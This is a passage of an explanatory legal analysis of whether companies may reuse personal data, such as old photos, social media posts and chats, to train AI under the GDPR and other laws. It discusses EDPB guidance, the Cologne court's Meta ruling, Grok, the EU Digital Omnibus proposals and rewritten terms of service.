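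The GDPR has applied only since 2018, but it covers training that happens now. The European directive it replaced also prohibited using data for incompatible purposes, so the site can't argue that its older pictures are unrestricted.

The link between the two purposes is weak. Members uploaded pictures so that people could look at them, and an image generator doesn't help anyone look at Inês's album. A description the site might use to cover both purposes, such as "improving our products", is so broad that it would link almost any two uses.

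The context doesn't help the site either. Inês knew it as a place to keep albums, and few people in 2012 could have imagined software that generates wedding pictures on request. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation paper from Britain's privacy regulator, treats what people reasonably expected when the processing began as a key factor. The ICO adds that the assessment may be easier for a company with a direct relationship with the people concerned. The site can email Inês about its plans, but it has no address for Marta.

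The pictures show faces, children and the insides of homes. Under the GDPR, an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify the person. The caption about Marta's operation is health data, which weighs against compatibility. Article 9 also separately bans processing special category data, such as health data, unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but Inês, not Marta, posted the caption.

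Most members would probably never notice any consequences. A few might find that the model could reproduce one of their photos or make convincing fakes of them. The site could reduce these risks by leaving out private albums, removing faces and names, dropping captions that mention health, and giving members several months to refuse. Encryption would do little, because it keeps photos from thieves, while here the site itself wants to use them.

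The original plan, with every picture and no safeguards, would probably fail. The site would then need consent, and Inês can't consent for Marta. No regulator has ruled on this invented case, but small changes to the facts would probably lead to different results:

| Change to the plan | Main factor | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model only helps members search their own albums for "beach" or "dog" | Link | Probably compatible, because it helps people find the pictures they stored |
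| The site was always a stock-photo library, where members offered pictures for reuse | Context | Easier to justify for the photographers, but not for the people in the pictures |
| The site uses only public landscapes, without people or names | Nature of the data | Probably compatible, since little personal data remains |
| The site sells albums to a face recognition company | Consequences | Almost certainly incompatible |
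| Members get a clear warning and can refuse before training starts | Safeguards | Could decide a close case, but wouldn't rescue the original plan |
| The 2012 terms mentioned "research and development" | Context | Little difference, because members couldn't have known what that would include |

### Why old consent doesn't carry over

Even if the new purpose is compatible, the site has to consider its legal ground. Recital 50 of the GDPR says a compatible purpose needs no legal ground separate from the one that allowed the collection. But the recital is part of the preamble, not the binding articles, and lawyers disagree about how far a company can rely on it. A cautious developer will identify a legal ground for the training anyway.

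Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, and if a company has several purposes, people must consent to each. When Inês agreed in 2012 to let the site display her wedding photos, her consent couldn't also have covered training a model that nobody had told her about. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a controller needs new consent for a new purpose unless another legal ground fits better.

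Many sites never relied on consent. They stored photos because their contract with the member required it, and that legal basis covers only what the service needs. Hosting albums does not require an image generator, so that basis does not cover using the photos to train one.

Consent is even less practical for scrapers, who usually can't contact the people whose data they take. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB says that people don't consent to scraping just by putting their data online. A website's failure to block crawlers in its robots.txt file doesn't count as consent either.

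### Legitimate interest in three steps

Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest, the ground in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how this ground applies to AI models. The Irish regulator asked for the opinion because national authorities had no common position.

The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. This is easy to do, since the EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to help users, which describes most chatbots.

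The developer must then show that the processing is necessary, meaning that training on the personal data serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would work just as well. If it could reach its goal with a model that used no personal data, it would have to use that model instead. Developers can argue that no alternative works as well because a smaller or cleaner corpus produces a worse model. They might cite Google's finding that models trained only on public-domain books did worse on some benchmarks.

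Finally, the developer balances its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The factors the EDPB lists include how private the data is, how many people it covers, whether they are children, and what they could reasonably expect. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect it. The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that Meta's interest in "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who couldn't expect such extensive processing, especially children.

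A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names with invented ones, waiting a while between collecting data and training on it, and letting people refuse in advance without giving a reason. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

In one example from the draft guidelines on scraping, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to sell a voice generator, and takes no precautions against misuse, fails this test and can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text generator generally passes if it uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public, respects copyright objections, publishes its sources, limits what the model memorizes, and helps people exercise their rights. Few large web corpora are likely to meet all these conditions. CommonPool, for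 instance, included résumés that the applicants may not have posted themselves.

Much of this balancing repeats the compatibility test, since both consider people's expectations, the sensitivity of the data and safeguards. But compatibility depends on how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, while legitimate interest depends on whether the developer's reasons outweigh the harm to other people. A supermarket could have an excellent reason to train a fraud detector on old loyalty-card records, even though fraud detection has little to do with the discounts its customers signed up for.

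In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI.

### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives people a right to object for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Marta could object because she doesn't want her employer to learn about her operation. She has this right even without an account, but she would first have to find out about the training.

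The EDPB treats an opt-out form that asks for no reason as one of the extra safeguards a company can offer. Objecting before training is much more useful than objecting afterwards, because removing one caption from a finished model is technically difficult.

### The exemption for research

Under Article 5(1)(b), reusing data for scientific research doesn't count as incompatible with the original purpose if the researchers have suitable safeguards, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. With those safeguards, a university could study how people photographed weddings in 2012 without showing that the study was close to the site's original purpose. The university would still need a legal ground, and an Article 9 exception for Marta's health data.

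The CNIL presumes that universities and public research centers are doing research when they build training datasets. Companies can do research too, but a privately funded project must normally meet five conditions to qualify: it aims at new results, develops original ideas, has an uncertain outcome, follows a planned scientific method, and produces findings that others can reproduce or apply elsewhere.

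The CNIL gives the example of a company that builds a prototype to show that a model can learn from less training data, documents its method and plans to publish. The photo site would have trouble meeting these conditions if it only wanted to build a competitive image generator and keep the method secret. Publishing a paper might help, but the site would still have to explain what it didn't already know.

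Researchers may also start with a less precise purpose than other developers and refine it as the project goes on. This is sensible because they often can't predict what they will find, but it means people know less at the start about how researchers will use their data.

### What the EDPB has left open

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can justify both developing and using AI models, though regulators have to examine each case. The opinion explicitly excludes the question of whether training is compatible with an earlier purpose. It says that Article 6(4) "may be relevant" and leaves national authorities to assess when it applies. It also leaves out a full analysis of special category data and only recalls some existing rulings. In one of them, the Court of Justice applied the Article 9 ban to a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item and the controller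 can't separate the items when collecting them.

The draft Guidelines 03/2026, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, don't fill the gap. Their paragraph on purpose limitation restates the rule and refers readers to the 2024 opinion. The guidelines also cover only data from outside an organization, so they don't deal with the photo site's plan to train on its own members' pictures, though the EDPB notes that data protection law still applies to such cases.

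The EDPB gives more guidance for an outsider who wants to scrape the same site. In one of its examples, a freely accessible platform doesn't prohibit scraping and warns its users that it might happen, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to take their data. In another, the platform blocks scrapers and says it doesn't allow the use of its users' data for AI, so users can't reasonably expect developers to take it. Inês's legal position would therefore depend partly on notices and settings she doesn't control.

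Scrapers can also argue that the compatibility test doesn't apply to them, because they are collecting the data for the first time and their purpose has always been training. The opposing argument is that Inês gave her pictures to the site for a purpose, and that this purpose should still apply after a scraper copies them. The EDPB recognizes people's interest in controlling data that they published for one purpose and a scraper took for another. But it mentions this interest as part of the balancing test and doesn't say whether Article 6(4) binds the scraper. Until it does, the company that made the original promise may face a stricter test than a scraper that copies the same pictures.

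### How specific a purpose must be

When developers describe their purposes, the EDPB expects them to explain what type of model they are building, what it should be able to do, and what they already know about its future use. This could include whether they will keep the model, sell it or use it only for research.

The CNIL requires developers to name both the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities. Even a purpose that isn't obviously vague, such as "Development of a model to identify a person's age", can fail because it doesn't say whether the model will examine faces, voices or writing. The CNIL also recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they can foresee and any functions that the design rules out. Marta would learn more from being told that the model can't generate real people's faces than from a long list of things it can draw.

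The ICO also considers "developing a generative AI model" too broad a purpose. It treats building a collection of scraped data, training a model on it and developing an application from the model as separate purposes. A developer that wants to train a second model on the same data must check compatibility again. The ICO presented these views in 2024 as "emerging thinking", and kept its position on purpose limitation when it responded to the consultation that December. Britain has since rewritten its compatibility rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act lists purposes that are automatically compatible, such as detecting crime and collecting taxes, but commercial AI training isn't one of them.

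### India, California and Singapore

Other countries have different rules for reusing data, and some exempt much of what people post in public:

| Place | Rule for a new purpose | Inês's public album |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Compatible purpose and a legal ground | Fully covered |
| India | Consent, or a use on a closed list | Exempt where Inês posted about herself, but not where she posted about Marta |
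| California | Reasonable expectations or a compatible disclosed purpose; otherwise consent | Largely exempt as publicly available information |
| Singapore | Consent that mentions AI, unless an exception applies | Probably exempt as publicly available data |

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground like legitimate interest, so organizations need consent unless their use is on a list that includes medical emergencies, court orders and employment. Ordinary commercial AI training isn't on the list. One entry covers data that people volunteer for a stated purpose, but only for that purpose. Research has a separate exemption, with conditions. These rules look stricter than Europe's, but the act doesn't cover information that people made public themselves, such as in public posts. The government's rules of November 2025 gave organizations 18 months to prepare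 for the act's main duties.

In California, a business may use personal information in ways that people reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Any other use requires consent. Regulations list what to consider, including the business's relationship with the customer, the type of information, and how clearly the business explained its plans. Their example of an unexpected use is a flashlight app collecting its users' locations.

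A site that trained on private albums would probably have trouble passing California's test, as it would with the compatibility test in Europe. But California's definition of personal information excludes most information that people have made available to the general public, so an album with no privacy restrictions could fall outside the test, even if its owner didn't expect it to be used for training. Many other American states have similar exemptions, and the United States has no general federal privacy law to fill this gap.

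Singapore's privacy regulator, PDPC (2026), issued advisory guidelines on generative AI on July 20, 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a company that relies on consent to train or fine-tune a large model must tell people specifically about AI development, and a notice about "new product development" is too vague. Five years earlier, South Korea's regulator reached a similar conclusion about Scatter Lab's phrase "developing new services". Companies in Singapore also can't require people to consent to AI training as a condition of a service, beyond what is reasonable to provide that service.

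A company needs this notice only if it relies on consent. Baker McKenzie explains that it should first check whether it can use an exception, such as those for research and business improvement. If companies can fit most training under the business improvement exception, many people will never receive the specific notice. Another exception covers publicly available data. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* explains that developers who want to scrape material behind a login, a paywall or a bot detector must consider what the barrier is for and whether the data is freely available elsewhere. If the data arguably isn't public, they must record their reasons for using it anyway.

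### Purpose limitation for models

The European test applies only to personal data, and a finished model might not contain any. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that this leaves a serious gap. They imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer their anonymized records and voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model to predict depression or anxiety from a person's voice, as the patients agreed. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it to assess people who call about a policy.

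If nobody can trace the numbers in the model back to a patient, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. The GDPR applies again when the insurer analyzes a caller's voice, but the promise to the patients doesn't protect the caller. The insurer can ask for consent, and callers who refuse may not get insurance. The hospital could also give the anonymized recordings to the insurer, which could then train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a medical research database that shared anonymized data with insurance companies, as evidence that this risk is realistic.

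They also think the existing test is weak even where it applies. Companies assess compatibility for themselves, using criteria that the two authors call "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". Research receives special treatment because it benefits the public, but a private business can later use a model made under that exemption.

They propose that developers be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training on an existing dataset, even an anonymized one, would have to prove why it was collected and stay within that purpose. They would also have to assess how others might use the model, and register it publicly if any of those uses were high-risk. Before releasing such a model for anyone to download, they would need an authority's permission. The authority could instead require them to keep the model on their own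 servers and control who used it.

These rules would protect the insurer's callers, who aren't in the training data. The EU's AI Act does less. It requires developers of high-risk systems to document why the personal data they use was originally collected, but the system doesn't have to serve that purpose.

One objection is that useful discoveries are often unexpected, so fixing the purpose in advance would prevent some of them. A model trained to diagnose depression might turn out to help a suicide hotline decide which calls are most urgent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that patients will be more willing to donate data if they know an insurer can't use the resulting model. That is plausible, but they don't measure how many more people would donate or how many good uses the rule would block. A broad purpose such as "medical care", their own example, would allow the hotline to use the model,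 but it might also allow a hospital to use it to decide whom to send home early.

Their rules also conflict with open-source AI, whose developers let people use a model for almost anything. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that developers could still publish models, and that the rules would restrict only how people used them. This would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognize this difficulty, so they suggest keeping riskier models on the developer's servers.

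The gap may be smaller than it looked when the paper appeared in January 2024. In December 2024, the EDPB said regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data. The GDPR still applies to models that aren't anonymous. But the hospital's voice model could be anonymous and still harm the insurer's callers, so better anonymization wouldn't answer the main criticism.

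The proposal is hardest to apply to models trained on the web. A hospital can say why it collected its patients' data, but a corpus of billions of pages has no single original purpose. A developer would have to show that its chatbot served the original purpose of every source, including parenting forums, wedding albums and résumés. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mention GPT-3 as a case where nobody can trace the individual processing steps any longer. For the same reason, its developer could hardly prove why each text was originally collected, so a strict version of the rule would probably prohibit most large language models.

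## How regulators and courts in Europe have applied the test

Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts is one of the most scrutinized cases of purpose drift in Europe. The posts were public, but many were years older than the models Meta wanted to train.

### Meta's pause and restart

In June 2024 Meta emailed its European users about a new privacy policy due to take effect on June 26. Pesch calls the email cryptic in *AI hot mess*. Only people who followed its links through several documents would have learned that Meta intended to train AI on their content without asking for consent. Users could object, but Meta had hidden the objection form so well that news sites published instructions for finding it.

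The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta replied that it would use only public content and leave out posts by minors. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, then asked the company to wait, and Meta postponed the training.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start the AI training on May 27. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the company had spent the intervening year working with the Irish commission and other authorities on safeguards, including the right to object and the removal of identifying details.

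The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on April 30, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reported. On May 12 it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court held a hearing on May 22 and rejected the whole application the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25). Meta began training on May 27, as planned.

### What the Cologne court decided

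The court applied the three-step test for legitimate interest. It accepted that Meta had a real and clearly described commercial interest in developing generative AI, and that posts from Europe would help its models reflect European languages and cultures.

On necessity, Meta persuaded the judges that it had examined alternatives, such as synthetic data, and that they wouldn't work as well. The court also cited a passage in the EU's AI Act that acknowledges that developers need vast amounts of data to train generative models. It inferred that legislators did not consider such training unlawful in principle.

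The balancing step depended partly on when people had posted. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that, in the court's view, users could expect AI training for anything they posted from June 26, 2024, because Meta had told them about its plans by then. That reasoning doesn't cover older posts, but the court still let Meta use them because it thought the safeguards were good enough. Meta used only public material, removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and gave people six weeks to object or make their posts private. The judges also thought a model would do limited harm by repeating something that anyone could already read.

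For people worried about purpose drift, the most important part of the ruling is that a user's surprise counted against Meta, but an opt-out and some filtering could outweigh it. The opt-out works best for people who still use their accounts. If the woman stopped using Facebook in 2015 and has since changed her email address, she may never have heard that she had six weeks to opt out.

The court came closest to addressing compatible purposes when it discussed what Meta was building. It suggested that a company may need to explain less if training only improves the service that collected the data, because users are more likely to expect that. Meta, however, was training a general model that it could market separately from Facebook and Instagram. The accounts by Freshfields and Taylor Wessing are about legitimate interest, and neither reports a separate finding under Article 6(4) on whether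 training was compatible with the original purpose.

### Health, religion and other people's posts

The consumer association also argued that Meta would be training on health data and other special category data. The court's answer depended on who had written the post. The GDPR has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, which covers a man who announces on his own public page that he has diabetes.

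The exception for sensitive data that people have made public themselves doesn't apply when someone else, such as a relative, posts the information. For this situation, the judges in the Meta case drew on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about Google's search engine. They reasoned that Meta wanted general patterns of language and wasn't targeting anyone, so the ban on processing sensitive data would apply only once the person asked Meta to remove the information.

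Pesch, a law professor, considers this the worst part of the judgment, because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions that allow a company to process special category data. The court's approach is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban on processing such data. The Cologne judges had a practical reason, since a strict reading might make it impossible to train on any large collection of posts. But that is a reason to change the law, and EU governments are now discussing a special exception for AI.

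The man with diabetes would also have trouble asking for removal. Pesch points out that Meta had no process for people to object to what others post about them, whether or not they have accounts. Meta says on its information page that it may still use details about people who have objected if they appear in someone else's public post.

### Facebook and Instagram in one dataset

The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from separate services unless the user agrees. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training data. PwC Legal notes that German law treats the act as a consumer protection law, which is why a consumer group could bring the claim.

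The court read the ban narrowly. In its view, a company combines data when it links the same person's information across services, for example to build an advertising profile, but not when it puts posts without direct identifiers into one unstructured collection. Pesch replies that the act is meant to stop dominant companies from exploiting the huge amounts of data they have accumulated, and that training on two platforms' posts could give them such an advantage.

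The judges thought their reading matched a European Commission decision of April 2025 about Meta's advertising, though Meta had shown them less than two pages of it. The Commission published the full decision in June. Freshfields finds the court's distinction in it, but Pesch says it does not discuss the scope of the ban. The decision dealt with targeted advertising based on user profiles, so it was unlikely to settle a question about training data.

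### A summary ruling after a six-hour hearing

The Cologne decision came from injunction proceedings, in which judges make a quick, provisional assessment. PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* explains that nobody can appeal such a ruling to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The association could still bring a full case, with more time and stricter rules of evidence.

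Pesch's account of the hearing relies on two people who were there, one of whom was involved on the association's side. They said the judges spent three of the six hours on the Digital Markets Act and concluded during the hearing that Meta's plan clearly violated it. The judges also suggested that Meta delay training by two or three months or begin with only one of its platforms, but Meta refused. A day later, the court ruled in Meta's favor. Pesch acknowledges that judges may change their minds after a hearing, but the three-page published minutes don't help explain why these judges did.

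The evidence was also thin. The court relied on statements by a Meta product manager as if he had made them under the formal procedure that exposes people to prosecution for lying, but both of Pesch's sources said he hadn't. The court also gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish commission had issued the night before the hearing. The release said that Meta had made significant improvements on the commission's recommendation, but it cited no articles of the GDPR.

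Pesch's most serious complaint is that the judgment never mentions Llama, the family of models that Meta was training, or what people would use it for. Meta lets outside developers download Llama and build on it, so the risks extend well beyond its own apps. Judges can hardly weigh the danger to the woman who wrote about her divorce without knowing where the model will be used.

Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta locally, had told the court that it had serious concerns and would start an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. After the ruling, it dropped the plan, citing the need for a consistent European position. Because the court had relied on the Irish regulator and the Hamburg regulator then followed the court, their apparent agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

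In June 2025, after the training had begun, a Dutch foundation called SOMI made another attempt to stop Meta's AI training, this time in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The state's Higher Regional Court dismissed the application on August 12 because SOMI had known about Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. So the court didn't decide whether the training was lawful. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging training already underway, which is legally different from the future training at issue in Cologne.

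No court appears to have ruled on the merits since then. After the Cologne decision, the news agency dpa-AFX quoted a campaigner planning an EU-wide case, who thought Meta could face claims from up to 400 million users. But Meta has now been training on the posts for a year and a half, and damages would not remove those posts from its models.

### X's Grok

The Irish commission treated X more severely, at least at first. X began training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts in May 2024, before all of those users had a way to refuse. Pesch recalls that many users learned about the training from another user's viral post. In August 2024 the commission asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power against a platform.

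X agreed to stop using the European posts it had collected for Grok between May 7 and August 1. In September it made the promise permanent and the commission ended the case, so the judge never decided whether X had a valid legal ground.

In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X's training on Europeans' public posts had been lawful and transparent. It doesn't appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. The commission opened another inquiry into X in February 2026, but that one is about sexualized images that Grok generated of real people, so its outcome won't settle the question about old posts.

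Meta and X used the same kind of data, but the Data Protection Commission handled them differently, mainly because Meta had told it in advance and agreed to wait. The commission does much of its AI work through such consultations, which it calls supervision, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of them. Consultation can get users a better objection form before training starts, which is far more useful than a fine years later. But it doesn't produce a reasoned decision that others can challenge, and the commission's December 2026 statement against training on private messages isn't such a decision either.

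### Britain's ten developers

Britain's regulator has also preferred persuasion. In 2024 it asked Meta to pause its plans to train AI on British users' data. Meta resumed them that September with a simpler objection form. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

On October 8, 2026, the Information Commission, which has replaced the ICO, announced that ten leading AI developers had changed their data protection practices or promised to do so. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the Commission also set out what it expects from developers on five topics, including transparency, their legal ground for training, and people's rights over their data. These expectations broadly match the EU's but differ in practical detail, the documents developers must keep, and the treatment of special category data.

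The promised changes should make it easier for people to find out about training and to use their rights. They don't settle whether the developers' earlier training was lawful, and because they cover only future practice, they don't remove people's old posts from models already trained. The regulator postponed dealing with AI agents and asked for evidence about them.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

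In its Digital Omnibus package of November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR to reduce the legal doubt. The package's amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the data protection part needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments* reproduces Article 88c, which opens by referring to processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating AI. Such processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests" where appropriate, unless another law requires consent or people's own interests outweigh the company's. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards the Commission attached, including using as little data as possible, transparency, and an unconditional right to object.

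The Council changed its mind about this article more than once:

| Date | Text | Legitimate interest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | Commission's proposal | Article 88c names it as a legal ground |
| April 15, 2026 | Council's second compromise | Article 88c removed |
| May 21, 2026 | Council's third compromise | Wording in its favor returns |
| September 2026 | Leaked Irish draft | Restored as Article 88bis |
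| October 21, 2026 | Council's negotiating position | Article 88bis kept, with a reference to the right to object |

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the April draft, but within about five weeks the draft again allowed AI systems to rely on legitimate interest. Tar and Newman (2026) reported the new wording in May in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The wording was probably in the recitals, which aren't binding. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that most of what remained of the Commission's reforms had moved to the recitals or to EDPB guidance.

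Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the rule back into the binding text. Under the version that governments agreed on in October, as summarized by Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, organizations may process personal data without consent to develop and operate an AI system or model, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Whichever legal ground they use, they must have safeguards and respect the right to object in Article 21.

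The two versions give people different rights to refuse. Marta, whose sister posted about her operation on the photo site in the earlier example, could have objected without giving a reason under the Commission's proposal, but would have to give one under the Council's text, as Article 21 already requires. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, complained that the leaked September draft had also dropped the Commission's wording on children, data minimization and transparency. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the reference to Article 21 was added later, at the request of some member states.

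For special category data, Cornelißen describes a narrower exception, covering only sensitive details that end up in training data incidentally. A company that finds such details must delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This gives developers a firmer legal basis than the Cologne court's reasoning, but also a clear duty to act when they find sensitive data.

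Under a less noticed change, a new Article 25a, pseudonymized data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. A developer that bought a defunct company's pseudonymized chat logs might then not have to apply purpose limitation to them. That would depend largely on how hard it is to recognize a person from the content of the messages.

### Certainty for developers, or decades of old data

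Industry wants the new article because it would spare companies from arguing about the legal ground separately in each country. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE calls it a real gain because it removes uncertainty that "has hindered European AI development". A startup with no lawyers to spare may well avoid personal data altogether if it can't predict what a regulator will say, while Meta can pay for a year of talks and a court case.

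Others doubt that the clause would change much. When the Council considered removing it, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted that dropping it would preserve the existing position, and the EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training. The two EU data protection bodies supported the clause in February 2026 if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

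noyb's *AI*, a statement of October 23, 2026, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". The group argues that it would let companies use anything they have collected over several decades, including old chats and posts on social media, as long as they do so "in the context of AI". Even people who have never been customers of an AI company would be affected. In noyb's view, the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because that right applies anyway. Schrems also thinks the change would mostly help the American companies that hold the most European data.

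noyb goes too far when it says that such processing would become lawful automatically. Cornelißen notes that a company would still have to balance its interest against people's rights, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it. The article also appears to deal only with the legal ground. If so, a company that wants to reuse its own customers' data would still have to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which could stop it from training on a decade of private chats. A scraper might escape that test, as it might today.

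Still, noyb has identified a real problem with the industry's argument. Regulators already accept that AI development can be a legitimate interest, so most of the uncertainty is in the balancing. If judges go on balancing each case as before, the new article will give developers little extra certainty. It can give them much more only if judges take it as a sign that developers should usually win, as noyb and the teachers' unions fear. The Cologne court had already drawn a similar conclusion from one passage in the AI Act.

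Several governments also had doubts. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real people's data and to anonymize it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR has always applied to every technology in the same way, and that a special rule for AI would end this.

### How Germany voted

Reports of Germany's vote seem to conflict. noyb says the Council approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany", but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

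The AI clause was only a small part of the 179-page package that governments voted on, and Germany most likely supported the clause but voted against the package for other reasons. In its known objections, Germany asked for stronger protection for trade secrets, a study of the effects of the new cookie rules, and a shorter wait before websites could ask again about cookies. On AI, it wanted to go further than the Irish draft. noyb's *KI*, a statement about the September leak, links to German proposals that would also have limited people's rights to be informed by AI companies and to have false data corrected.

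### Waiting for Parliament

None of this is law yet. As Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), negotiations can't start until Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The two members in charge of the file disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she won't compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the center-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October.

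In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without prior consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Companies can already do this if they pass the legitimate interest test, so some respondents may have been rejecting current law as well as the EU proposal.

Until the law changes, developers have to follow the existing test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on November 10, say that companies shouldn't automatically choose legitimate interest because it seems less demanding than other grounds, and that they must assess all three steps and document the result before processing the data.

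## Changing the terms after the data are collected

Companies that want to reuse their customers' data to train AI often rewrite their privacy policies first, because they collected the data under terms that described other uses. Meta did this before it trained on Europeans' old posts. Reusing this data can give companies much more to train on. In *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*, Tan quotes a researcher at Epoch AI who estimated that companies such as Google and Meta hold private data that could be ten times the size of the pool of public data.

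### How new terms reach old data

Suppose Tomasz has kept a diary in a note-taking app since 2014. When he signed up, he gave the company a license to copy, modify and display his notes, which it needs for ordinary work such as backing up a page or resizing a photo. Lawyers tend to write these licenses broadly, so this one may already be broad enough to cover AI training. The privacy policy, which lists what the company does with personal data, is usually narrower.

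In 2026 the company adds a few words to that list, such as "and to train AI models". The policy probably lets it announce changes just by posting the new version on its website, though a more careful company would send an email or show a message in the app. The company also adds a switch, on by default, to the settings page and sets a date after which it will treat anyone who still has an account as having accepted. Tomasz broke his hip in the spring and hasn't opened the app for months, so he misses the deadline without knowing about it.

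Whether the company can now train on the diary depends on which notes the new terms cover. If they apply to all "content you store with us", the company can use twelve years of entries. If they apply only to notes written after the change, the existing entries are excluded, and Tomasz can decide what to write in future with the new terms in mind. In Europe the company would still need a legal ground and a compatible purpose, whatever its terms allowed. In the United States, much more depends on the terms.

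### Google in 2023 and Adobe in 2024

In July 2023 Google changed eight words in its privacy policy. Google had described using public information to train its "language models" and build features like Google Translate. It changed "language models" to "AI models" and added Bard, its chatbot at the time, and its cloud AI services to the listed features. Google was mainly disclosing more about something it already did, though many people took the edit as a grab for new data. Most of those whose web pages Google copied had made no agreement with Google about them, so there were no terms to change.

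In June 2024, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, asked customers to accept terms that mentioned automated access to their work. Many illustrators thought this meant AI training. Adobe replied that it had never trained generative AI on customers' content. On June 18 it added explanations to the top of some sections of the terms, as Tan reported.

Customers protested about new wording in Adobe's terms, which Adobe said had nothing to do with training AI. However, Adobe had already trained its image generator, Firefly, on pictures that photographers and illustrators had submitted to its Adobe Stock marketplace, many of them before Firefly existed. It relied on the license those contributors had given under the earlier terms.

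### Recent changes, word by word

In July 2025 the file-sending service WeTransfer announced terms that would have let it use customers' files to improve machine learning models for content moderation. After artists objected, the company removed the reference to machine learning within days and said it didn't use customers' files to train AI. The revised terms still let WeTransfer use files for "operating, developing, and improving" the service. The public denial probably protects customers more than the removal does, since a company can argue that "improving" includes training.

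Anthropic changed its terms for Claude the next month. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users "the choice" to let the company train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by October 8 if they wanted to keep using Claude. (A law firm note, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), gives the deadline as September 28.) If users allowed training, Anthropic would keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not cover business customers' data.

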